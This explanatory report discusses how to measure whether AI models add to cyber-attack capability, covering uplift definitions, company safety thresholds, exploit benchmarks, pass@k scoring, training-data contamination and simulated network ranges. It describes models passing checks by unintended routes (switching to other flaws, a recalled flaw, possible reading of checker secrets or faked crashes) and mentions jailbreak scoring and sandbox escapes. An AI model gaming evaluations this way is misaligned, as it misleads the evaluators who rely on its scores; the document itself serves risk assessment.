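# Judging whether a new AI model really adds to cyber-attack capability: tests, elicitation and comparison with smaller models

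## What it means for cyber uplift to be real

Cyber uplift is the gain in success, speed or cost that an attacker gets from an AI model over the best alternative already available. AI companies try to estimate it before they release a new model, and in 2026 a public dispute broke out over those estimates. On April 7 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. The company's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described "a leap in these cyber skills" and reported thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held the model back from general release and offered selected organisations up to $100 million in usage credits to search important software for flaws. Many people accepted the claim of a leap, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune of "an industrywide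 panic". Others thought the claim was exaggerated. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* pointed to a well-known benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, and called the difference "solid incremental progress". *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, from the security startup AISLE, reported that small, free models recovered much of the showcased analysis once AISLE's staff had isolated the relevant code.

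### Capability, uplift and risk

People in this dispute often confuse three claims. A capability claim is about the model alone, namely that it completes more tasks than some other model under stated test conditions. Newport's two percentages support a capability claim, and they can also be read less modestly, since the failure rate fell by half. An uplift claim is about a person who has a goal and several ways to reach it, including the new model. A risk claim is that break-ins in the real world become more frequent or more damaging.

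Someone can accept the capability claim and doubt the risk claim. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, did so in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). He called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said that what people know about its effect in the field did not justify the official response.

Uplift is a subtraction:

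uplift = (success rate with the new model) − (success rate with the best available alternative)

The attacker's skill, the target, the time and the money must be the same on both sides of the comparison, so that only the tool differs. The hard part is choosing which baseline to subtract. As an invented example, suppose a moderately skilled attacker has a week to break into a test system and succeeds 60 times in 100 with the new model.

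| Alternative | Success with the alternative | Success with the new model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, only a search engine and ordinary hacking tools | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Last year's commercial model | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| A free open-weight model | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

A company could truthfully publish any of the three differences. By the definition above, though, the uplift is 5 points, because a sensible attacker without the new model would use the free one. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot monitor its use or take it back.) If the attacker cannot get the hardware to run the free model, the uplift is 20 points. The 50-point difference measures what AI as a whole has added, which is worth knowing but is little help in judging the latest release.

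The difference between two success rates can also understate a large change. A model that raises success from 1% to 3% adds only two percentage points, but an attacker who tries a thousand targets then breaks into thirty instead of ten. If two models succeed equally often but one costs a tenth as much to run, the cheaper model's uplift over the other comes entirely from its lower cost.

Getting from uplift to risk takes more terms. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack, each with four factors:

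expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In the invented example, going from 55% to 60% raises expected damage by about 9% if nothing else changes. If the new model also makes attacks so much easier to launch that each attacker tries twice as often, damage more than doubles. Murray and colleagues therefore separate "efficacy uplift" (a better chance of success) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger or better defended victims). In seven of their nine scenarios, they estimated that the best AI of the time raised total risk above the baseline, though they advised against using the exact figures for decisions. Their baseline is an attacker who makes little or no use of AI (the top row of the table), so a new model could raise risk above it while adding almost nothing to what last year's model already provided.

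Two of these factors depend heavily on people who may never use the new model. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Insurance Journal that ransomware attacks already take under an hour and that most threats still do not rely on AI. If defenders use the same model to find and repair flaws first, risk can fall even while the model gives real uplift to each attacker who has it.

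### The stages of an attack

An attack on an organisation's computers involves a sequence of steps. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, sorts them into fourteen broad tactics, from reconnaissance to damage. Tests of AI models concentrate on a few parts of this sequence.

Discovery means finding a security flaw in software, by reading the code or by running the program on unusual inputs until it misbehaves. Most of the publicity about Mythos Preview concerned discovery. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

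Triage means deciding which suspected flaws are real and which are serious, and it takes up much of the experts' time. A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos Preview told Insurance Journal that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone knew what to do with "for months if not years", and that the hard part was validating, ranking and fixing them. Anthropic hired outside experts to check 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they agreed exactly with the severity the model had assigned. This triage result also matters to attackers, who lose days to every false lead.

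Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, stress that this is far from a "proof of concept", which shows that someone can trigger the flaw. Triggering it may only crash a program, whereas a full exploit gives the attacker a usable capability, such as running their own code on the victim's machine.

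After the first break-in, the attacker has to move through the network. They control one computer, usually an unimportant one, and must find others, collect passwords, gain higher privileges and reach the system that matters. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that even expert-level security puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps and takes human experts hours, days or weeks.

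A gain at one of these stages may add little if another stage is the bottleneck. For example, a criminal group might find twenty usable flaws a month but have only enough staff to turn two of them into working exploits. A model that found two hundred flaws would still leave the group with two exploits, while a model that wrote exploits could give it up to twenty from the flaws the group already finds.

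Anthropic's models show this split between finding flaws and exploiting them. Opus 4.6 was good at finding them. Carlini and colleagues sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that it had found, and every one was real. But when they asked it to turn flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. An attacker with only the older model and no skills of their own would have had plenty of flaws but hardly any way to use them. Mythos Preview did not close the gap entirely. It found a flaw in a widely used kind of software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

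Attackers can also skip stages. Someone who buys a stolen password needs no flaw, and someone who reads a public security notice can attack machines that nobody has updated. For them, a model that excels at finding flaws adds nothing to the first step, though it may help in later stages.

Improvement at one stage of an attack sometimes helps at another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it is good at writing exploits, and a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. The reviewers found a clear advance in exploit development. They were unsure about discovery, the stage that made the headlines, because companies were spending far more on the search than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

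Failures are also harder to interpret when an attack requires a chain of steps. In its first round of tests, the AI Security Institute put Mythos Preview on a simulated network with industrial control equipment. The model did not finish because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

### How safety frameworks word the threshold

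The large AI companies have each published a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities that would oblige the company to add safeguards or hold a model back. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of these companies, collected its six members' cyber thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The table gives a selection, as worded in January 2026. The last column shows whether each threshold names an alternative to compare the model with.

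| Company | What the model would have to do | Alternative named |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give "material uplift" that lets a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Google DeepMind | Give "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
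| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, automatically | None |
| Microsoft (level "High") | Give "meaningful uplift" to a person of low to medium skill in highly disruptive attacks | None |
| OpenAI (level "High") | Remove existing bottlenecks to larger operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None |

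Only Amazon's wording meets the definition of uplift given above, and even Amazon doesn't define "material", so it is unclear whether an uplift of 5 points would count, or 20. The Forum acknowledges that because "significant" is ambiguous, each developer has to judge for itself how much uplift is acceptable, and outsiders will struggle to compare different companies' verdicts. It suggests that the industry might agree on a meaning.

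*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an outside review, graded twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

They also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If each new model adds 5 points to what rivals already offer, no single release looks material, yet after ten releases attackers have gained 50 points. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses one for a single threshold on biological and chemical weapons, where the comparison is a world with access only to "the best AI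 models as of 2023". But after a few years every strong model clears a fixed baseline, which makes it useless for judging a new release. A company that wanted to measure both the cumulative increase and the effect of a new release would have to report a comparison with the fixed baseline and another with existing models.

Meta and OpenAI mostly avoid the baseline by describing a task that the model must accomplish. That is easier to check, but it can miss a model that helps people a great deal without doing the whole task. The April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's "High" threshold "sounds pretty vague" and that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates anything. The Forum also notes that most thresholds concern novices, and that the frameworks generally do not discuss what highly skilled, well-funded groups would gain, although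 those groups may be able to do the most harm.

The wording has practical consequences. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

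### One output, two dates

A draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 treats the baseline more exactly. It proposes a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The rating depends on four scores. Three cover how many different offensive tasks the jailbreak works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into a running attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The fourth, "capability gain (also known as uplift)", measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and comparable AI systems. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding counts as informational. Unreliable output also lowers the score, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise to pick out the good answers.

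Anthropic illustrates the criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, the capability gain would have been large, on the draft's assumption that no other tool or model could find it then. Today the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the gain is zero, which makes the overall severity zero too. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the severity level changes, in Anthropic's words, "because the baseline moved".

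An uplift figure therefore needs a date. The example also shows that a flaw can remain dangerous even when the model's uplift is zero. An unpatched machine is as open to attack as it was in 2021, but the attacker no longer needs the model.

Anthropic applies the same comparison to Claude Fable 5, a model it offers to the general public. It aims to block what it calls "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning flaws "not easily found by other widely available models". In principle, it also aims to allow searches for flaws that other models can find, because defenders need to run such searches. The abilities of small free models therefore help determine what Anthropic permits a large one to do. Much depends on what counts as "easily", because a model that spots a flaw when shown the right twenty lines of code may never find it among millions.

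## Capture-the-flag and exploitation benchmarks

Most published evidence about a model's offensive skill comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a program can score with little or no human help. Benchmarks suit claims about capability because every model attempts the same tasks. They are weaker evidence of uplift because nobody in the test chooses between the new model and existing tools.

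### From puzzles to real software

The simplest design is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a puzzle borrowed from hacking competitions. The designers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, where a player can reach it only by exploiting a weakness. The model works in an isolated copy of the system, typing commands, reading the results and trying again until it submits a string or runs out of time. A program checks the string against the flag, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

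Newer benchmarks replace the puzzles with flaws that once existed in real software. The designers rebuild the version of a program that contained the flaw and decide how much to tell the model. They might provide only the source code, or add a written description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, or the maintainers' later fix, which shows where the mistake was. Each clue removes part of what an attacker would have to work out, so two benchmarks that use the same flaws can measure different skills.

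The table compares six designs. Epoch AI describes the first three in an appendix to its review. The other three come from *CyberGym* (2025), Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026), and *ExploitGym* (2026) by Wang, Schiller and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions | The puzzle | The right flag |
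| AI Security Institute's narrow tasks | Puzzles in four tiers of difficulty | The puzzle | The right flag |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known flaws | In OpenAI's version, neither the source code nor a description of the flaw | Any one of eight results, such as access to protected files |
| CyberGym | 1,507 old flaws from 188 projects | Source code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one |
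| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser | Source code, a short description and the repair | Up to 16 steps, the last of which is running the attacker's own code |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running code without permission, by means of the given flaw |

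Cybench and the Institute's tasks cover many skills on small systems. The Institute scores its four tiers (technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert) separately, so a model that has mastered the easy tasks can still show progress on the hard ones. Cybench gives a single score for tasks of very different difficulty. It has only 40 tasks, so luck can noticeably affect the score. For a model that solves about half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

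CyberGym is far larger, but its tasks end once the model makes the program crash, so it mainly measures whether a model can reproduce a flaw from a description. Newport compared CyberGym scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI now uses 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in a later system card (the report on tests and safeguards that a company publishes with a model). This reduces Mythos Preview's lead from 16.5 points to about 9.

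Lee and Brumley object that a single pass-or-fail result doesn't show where a model gets stuck, so they divide an exploit into 16 steps in five stages. The V8 engine confines its own memory in a sandbox, so a flaw in the engine doesn't automatically expose the rest of the program. An attacker has to break out of the sandbox before running their own code. The next table shows how many of the 41 flaws each of four models took to each stage, counting the best result from three runs.

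| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Got beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the same runs, Mythos Preview led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 at triggering the flaw and by 18 to 0 at finishing an exploit. If only finished exploits counted, GPT-5.5 would rank no higher than Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model. Whether Mythos Preview appears to be steady progress or a leap therefore depends on which stage a benchmark measures.

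The targets are hard ones. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind in the current version of V8. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per run, so three runs on all 41 flaws come to roughly $1,400 for each flaw that it fully exploited. (The reward is for winning a race, so it isn't a measure of what the human work costs.)

ExploitGym covers much more software and starts the model further along by giving it an input that already triggers the flaw. The flag is new in every run, so a model cannot have memorised it. In the main experiment, with a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and Opus 4.6 solved 15. But on the Linux kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the most telling category, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 22 tasks to 12.

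These results come from systems with several standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview solved only 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 only 21 of its 120. ExploitBench keeps V8's normal defences on throughout, which is one reason why comparing percentages between the two benchmarks is of little use.

### One attempt or many

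Another difference is the number of attempts behind a score. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose a model has probability p of solving the task each time, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row. Its pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, is therefore about 65%. One company could report 65% and another 10% for equally good models if the first used pass@10 and the second used pass@1.

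A reader can't correct for this with the formula, because a published score is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model averages 10% on a benchmark with one attempt per task. If it has a 10% chance on every task, ten attempts will raise its score to about 65%. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts will leave its score at 10%. Only the task-by-task results show which case applies.

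Testers usually make n attempts, count the c successes and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. For its own CTF test, OpenAI made 16 attempts per task and reported pass@12. By this formula, a task that the model solved once in 16 attempts scores 75%, and a task that it solved twice scores 95%. With a single attempt, the same two tasks would score about 6% and 12.5%.

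OpenAI's score on that test rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). These two figures can be compared with each other, but not with Cybench scores or the AI Security Institute's, which are averages of single attempts.

The right k depends on the attacker. Someone building an exploit on their own computer can try k times and keep whatever works, at k times the cost of one attempt. Someone already inside a victim's network may set off an alarm with the first failure, so pass@1 is the better guide in that case.

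### Scores in 2026

Anthropic later wrote that when it released Mythos Preview in April, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model's abilities. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared in May. By September, a model had reached the top of ExploitBench.

The most detailed recent scores are in two system cards from that month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 also includes a test in which the model receives known crashes in Firefox 147 and must turn one into a working exploit. Astra's score on ExploitGym comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

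| Test | Earlier in 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, running the model's own code | Mythos Preview: 18 of 41 flaws, best of three runs | Astra: 41 of 41 flaws, best of five runs. Mythos 5.1: 222 of 410 separate runs |
| ExploitGym, exploits using the given flaw | Mythos Preview: 17%. GPT-5.5: 13% | Astra: 42%. Mythos 5.1: 30% |
| Firefox 147, working exploits | Mythos 5: 88%. Opus 5: 52% | Mythos 5.1: 98% |

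The progress since spring is large, but the table can't be used to rank Astra against Mythos 5.1. On ExploitBench, OpenAI took the best of five runs, whereas Anthropic counted 222 successes from single runs, half of them with automatic prompts to keep trying. On ExploitGym, OpenAI limited how much text the model could produce but not how long it could run, while Wang and colleagues had stopped each run after two hours. OpenAI and Anthropic also both used a revised version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks.

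Claude Fable 5.1 has no separate entry. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. When Fable 5.1's safeguards detect risky cyber work, they usually pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore treats Fable's cyber performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

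Most of the older tests can no longer separate the leading models. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym, meaning its scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym from its system cards, and OpenAI has retired both CVE-Bench and its own CTF test. Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. SRE-Bench, one of the replacements, tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, and it is already nearly saturated. Astra solved 99.2% of its 262 tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

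Saturation also confused the debate over Mythos Preview. Several of the tests first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the two models looked similar. Once results from harder tests came in, Epoch AI found a clear gap between them in exploit development.

### Answers in the training data

A model can score well on old flaws because its training data described them. OpenAI warns that this may have inflated Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench. In its example, Astra was given a description of a 2023 flaw and the fix for it, but failed to exploit that flaw. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to run its own code. ExploitBench's final check tests whether the model's code ran, regardless of which flaw it used.

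Astra needed skill as well as memory in this example, because it still had to build something that worked. But the score overstates the attacker's gain, since anyone can look up a published flaw. This kind of contamination can also exaggerate the difference between an old model and a new one, because the new model has usually trained on more recent text, which contains more of the answers.

To avoid the problem, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra*. The commentary treats the gap between that score and 100% as the measure of how much it matters whether flaws are old or recent.

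Memory probably accounts for part of the drop, but nobody can tell how much from these two numbers. The 100% credits the best of five runs, while OpenAI describes the second result as a rate of code execution, which may be an average over runs. The new flaws may also be harder, since Epoch AI notes that the original 41 were known, or strongly suspected, to allow an attacker to run their own code. Memory also doesn't account for everything Astra can do. On the recent flaws, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws along the way.

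ExploitGym has some protection against memorised answers, because most of its tasks have no publicly available complete exploit. SRE-Bench goes further by using 19 programs that its makers wrote privately.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Real software has many flaws, so a model can capture the flag by a route the designers didn't intend. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second check to ExploitGym, in which another AI model reads the record of each successful run and decides whether the exploit used the given flaw. This check changed the results a great deal.

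| Model | Flags captured | Of these, through the given flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 tasks on the first count and by 37 on the second. Wang and colleagues use the second because it compares the models on identical work, though the first is arguably closer to what an attacker cares about. When the researchers read the records, they found that models that switched flaws had usually noticed a more useful one close to the one they were given. In rarer cases, a model had decided that the given flaw was useless and searched the program for another. Switching in these ways takes real offensive skill, although some of the flags may reflect prior knowledge of flaws in old software.

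To test the AI judges, two of the researchers checked a sample of runs by hand, 58 of which had clear answers. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans on all 58. One based on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two, in which the exploit had used a different flaw. It should have rejected 28 runs in the sample, so its error rate on such runs was about 7%. Only the Opus 4.6 judge assessed Mythos Preview's runs. At that error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the ranking.

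The grading in the Mythos 5.1 card is harder to assess because each model judged its own exploits. The same blind spot could affect both the exploit and the model's judgment of it. The captured flag still proves that some exploit worked, so the only doubt is which flaw the model used.

Lee and Brumley avoided AI judges altogether. Their checking program plants random secrets in the system and repeats each test under changed conditions, so a model can't pass by printing a claim of success or copying a number from an earlier run. While building the benchmark, they found that a model could have read the checker's secrets from the disk or faked a crash, and they fixed both problems. These checks make it very hard to pass with a false claim, but as Astra's borrowed flaw shows, strictly checking the outcome doesn't establish how the model achieved it. As a separate precaution, the revised ExploitGym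 cuts off internet access for the whole run.

### Faulty tasks and true ceilings

Some tasks are impossible, so a perfect model would score less than 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that the real ceiling is lower still. The instructions also don't make it clear that only a crash from the described flaw counts. If any crash counted, leading models would pass more than 95% of the tasks, so much of the gap between a score in the eighties and 100% may come from crashes caused by other flaws.

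ExploitGym has a much lower ceiling. Many real flaws can crash a program but give an attacker no way to run code, and the designers did not remove them. In private correspondence with Epoch AI, they estimated that 60 to 70% of the flaws are exploitable under the test's default conditions. Taking 65% of 898 gives about 584 solvable tasks. On that basis:

| Model | Share of all tasks solved | Share of solvable tasks, if the ceiling is 65% |
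|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13% | 21% |
| Mythos Preview | 17% | 27% |
| Astra | 42% | 65% |

If the estimated ceiling is right, Astra's score of 42% means it solved about two thirds of the tasks that anyone could solve. Its share would be 71% with a ceiling of 60%, and 61% with a ceiling of 70%. The estimate predates the revised set of tasks that OpenAI used. Nobody has a working exploit for every task, so the ceiling remains a matter of expert judgement.

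Impossible tasks also make failures hard to interpret. Opus 4.7 solved only 7 ExploitGym tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped early because it judged the flaw unexploitable. It may sometimes have been right, but giving up is scored as a failure even when it is correct. Refusals on safety grounds also count as failures.

A benchmark's grader can itself be at fault. SEC-bench Pro asks models to find flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. OpenAI found that the public version of its grader could not accurately trace crashes to the faulty code, which limited the score any model could reach. OpenAI improved the grader and told the maintainer.

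### Why discovery has so few benchmarks

Models have not yet saturated ExploitGym, but in June 2026 Epoch AI could find no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. The gap is awkward because discovery made the headlines in the Mythos dispute.

Exploits are comparatively easy to grade because the model's code either runs or doesn't, and designers can make the task harder by turning on another defence. Searches for unknown flaws are harder to grade because a real program contains an unknown number of them. If a model reports a flaw that isn't on the designers' list, it could be a false alarm or a genuine discovery, and it often takes an expert to tell. Designers can avoid this problem by accepting only crashes, but strong models already produce crashes easily, and some serious flaws, such as a missing password check, never cause one. Old flaws are poor hidden answers because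 their repairs are public. Testers who use new flaws have to keep the details private until the maintainers have repaired the software, and once the repair is public, those flaws have the same problem as old ones.

Companies therefore run many of their discovery tests in private. Anthropic has one called OSS-Fuzz, named after the Google project that supplies its roughly 830 starting points. The model receives a fully patched program with no hint about where to look, and must find a flaw and exploit it as fully as possible. A crash earns 0.2 points, and control over what the program does next earns 1 point.

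| Model | Trials with at least a crash | Full scores |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

Anthropic concludes that the three models are about equally good at finding flaws and that Mythos 5.1 is better at exploiting them. In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic drew a similar contrast between that model, which had no special training in cyber tasks, and Mythos 5. The similar scores in the first column could also mean that 80% is close to the ceiling, because the programs are fully patched and some may contain no flaw that any model could find from the given starting point. Earlier models had more room to differ, with Opus 4.8 producing a crash in 61.5% of trials and Mythos Preview in 76.7%. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic reported better discovery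 again in November.

FrontierCyber, a private test by the security company Irregular, leaves more room for scores to rise. It gives the model a goal on current, real software or hardware, with no planted flaw or set route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, "Elite". Some challenges let the model use a known flaw, so the score mixes finding flaws with exploiting them. Irregular's difficulty labels are predictions, and they fit the results poorly. Sol solved 17% of the "Hard" challenges and 14% of the "Easy" ones, and Astra did better on "Hard" than on "Medium". The overall gain is therefore more informative than the gain at any one level.

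Public alternatives are beginning to appear. SEC-bench Pro has 183 flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find, trigger and repair flaws, using 920 real ones from 139 open-source projects. Both use flaws already on record, so the training data of later models may include the answers.

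## Simulated network attacks

A benchmark of single tasks gives the model one puzzle or one flaw at a time, so even a perfect score doesn't establish that the model could carry out a whole intrusion. A cyber range tests this more directly. It is a simulated network, usually that of a small fictional company, in which the model has to reach a distant goal such as a protected database. Without being told which machine to attack first, the model has to explore, choose a route, keep track of the machines and passwords it has found, and notice when an earlier step has gone wrong. A run can take many hours, and a model can hold only a limited amount of text in view. On long runs the test software therefore condenses the earlier history, which may remove details that looked unimportant at the time but that the model needs later.

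### Why a chain is harder than its links

Irregular also has a test of whole attacks. Its *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the test's design, reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but for a model with these weaknesses, they would seem to overestimate it.

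Single tasks can also hide progress once models are good at them. On Irregular's single network-attack tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%, but on CyScenarioBench's full scenarios, Sol averaged 27% and Astra 59%.

Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the run ends at the first step the model can't get past, and the chance of getting past a step is always p. Then

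chance of finishing = p^32

average steps completed = p + p^2 + … + p^32

| Chance of getting past each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A rise in the success rate per step from 95% to 99% would look small in a test of single steps, but it nearly quadruples the chance of finishing the chain. Ranges therefore stay informative after single tasks have become too easy. For the same reason, a sudden jump in completed attacks can come from a modest improvement in the underlying skills. The jump still matters in practice, because an attacker who wants the database has to complete the attack.

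### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Most public range results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its range The Last Ones imitates a company network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder. The model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to steal data from an internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones for scoring. Another range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and imitates an industrial control system, the equipment that runs machinery in a plant. In both ranges, the designers chained the weaknesses so that each step makes the next one possible.

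AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) estimate 14 hours in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, so the figure is only approximate. They tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), GPT-4o from OpenAI completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got further than three.

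The best single run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which Folkerts and colleagues equate to about 6 of the 14 expert hours (43%). By this estimate, the completed steps would take an expert an average of about 16 minutes each, and the ten missed steps about 48 minutes each. A gain of five steps late in the attack therefore represents more expert work than a gain of five steps near the start.

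In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, as many as any of the seven earlier models completed in its best run. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in the same comparison. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, and larger token budgets raise scores.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10 runs in AISI's first report on that model, and in 3 of 10 in AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then AISI had also tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

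### Average steps and completed attacks

These two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model gets stuck at step 28 in every run, while another finishes 4 runs out of 10 and stops at step 10 in the rest. The first has the higher average, 28 steps compared with 18.8, but only the second ever finishes. Someone who wants to leave a model running unattended would choose the second, while a skilled attacker who could take over at step 28 might prefer the first.

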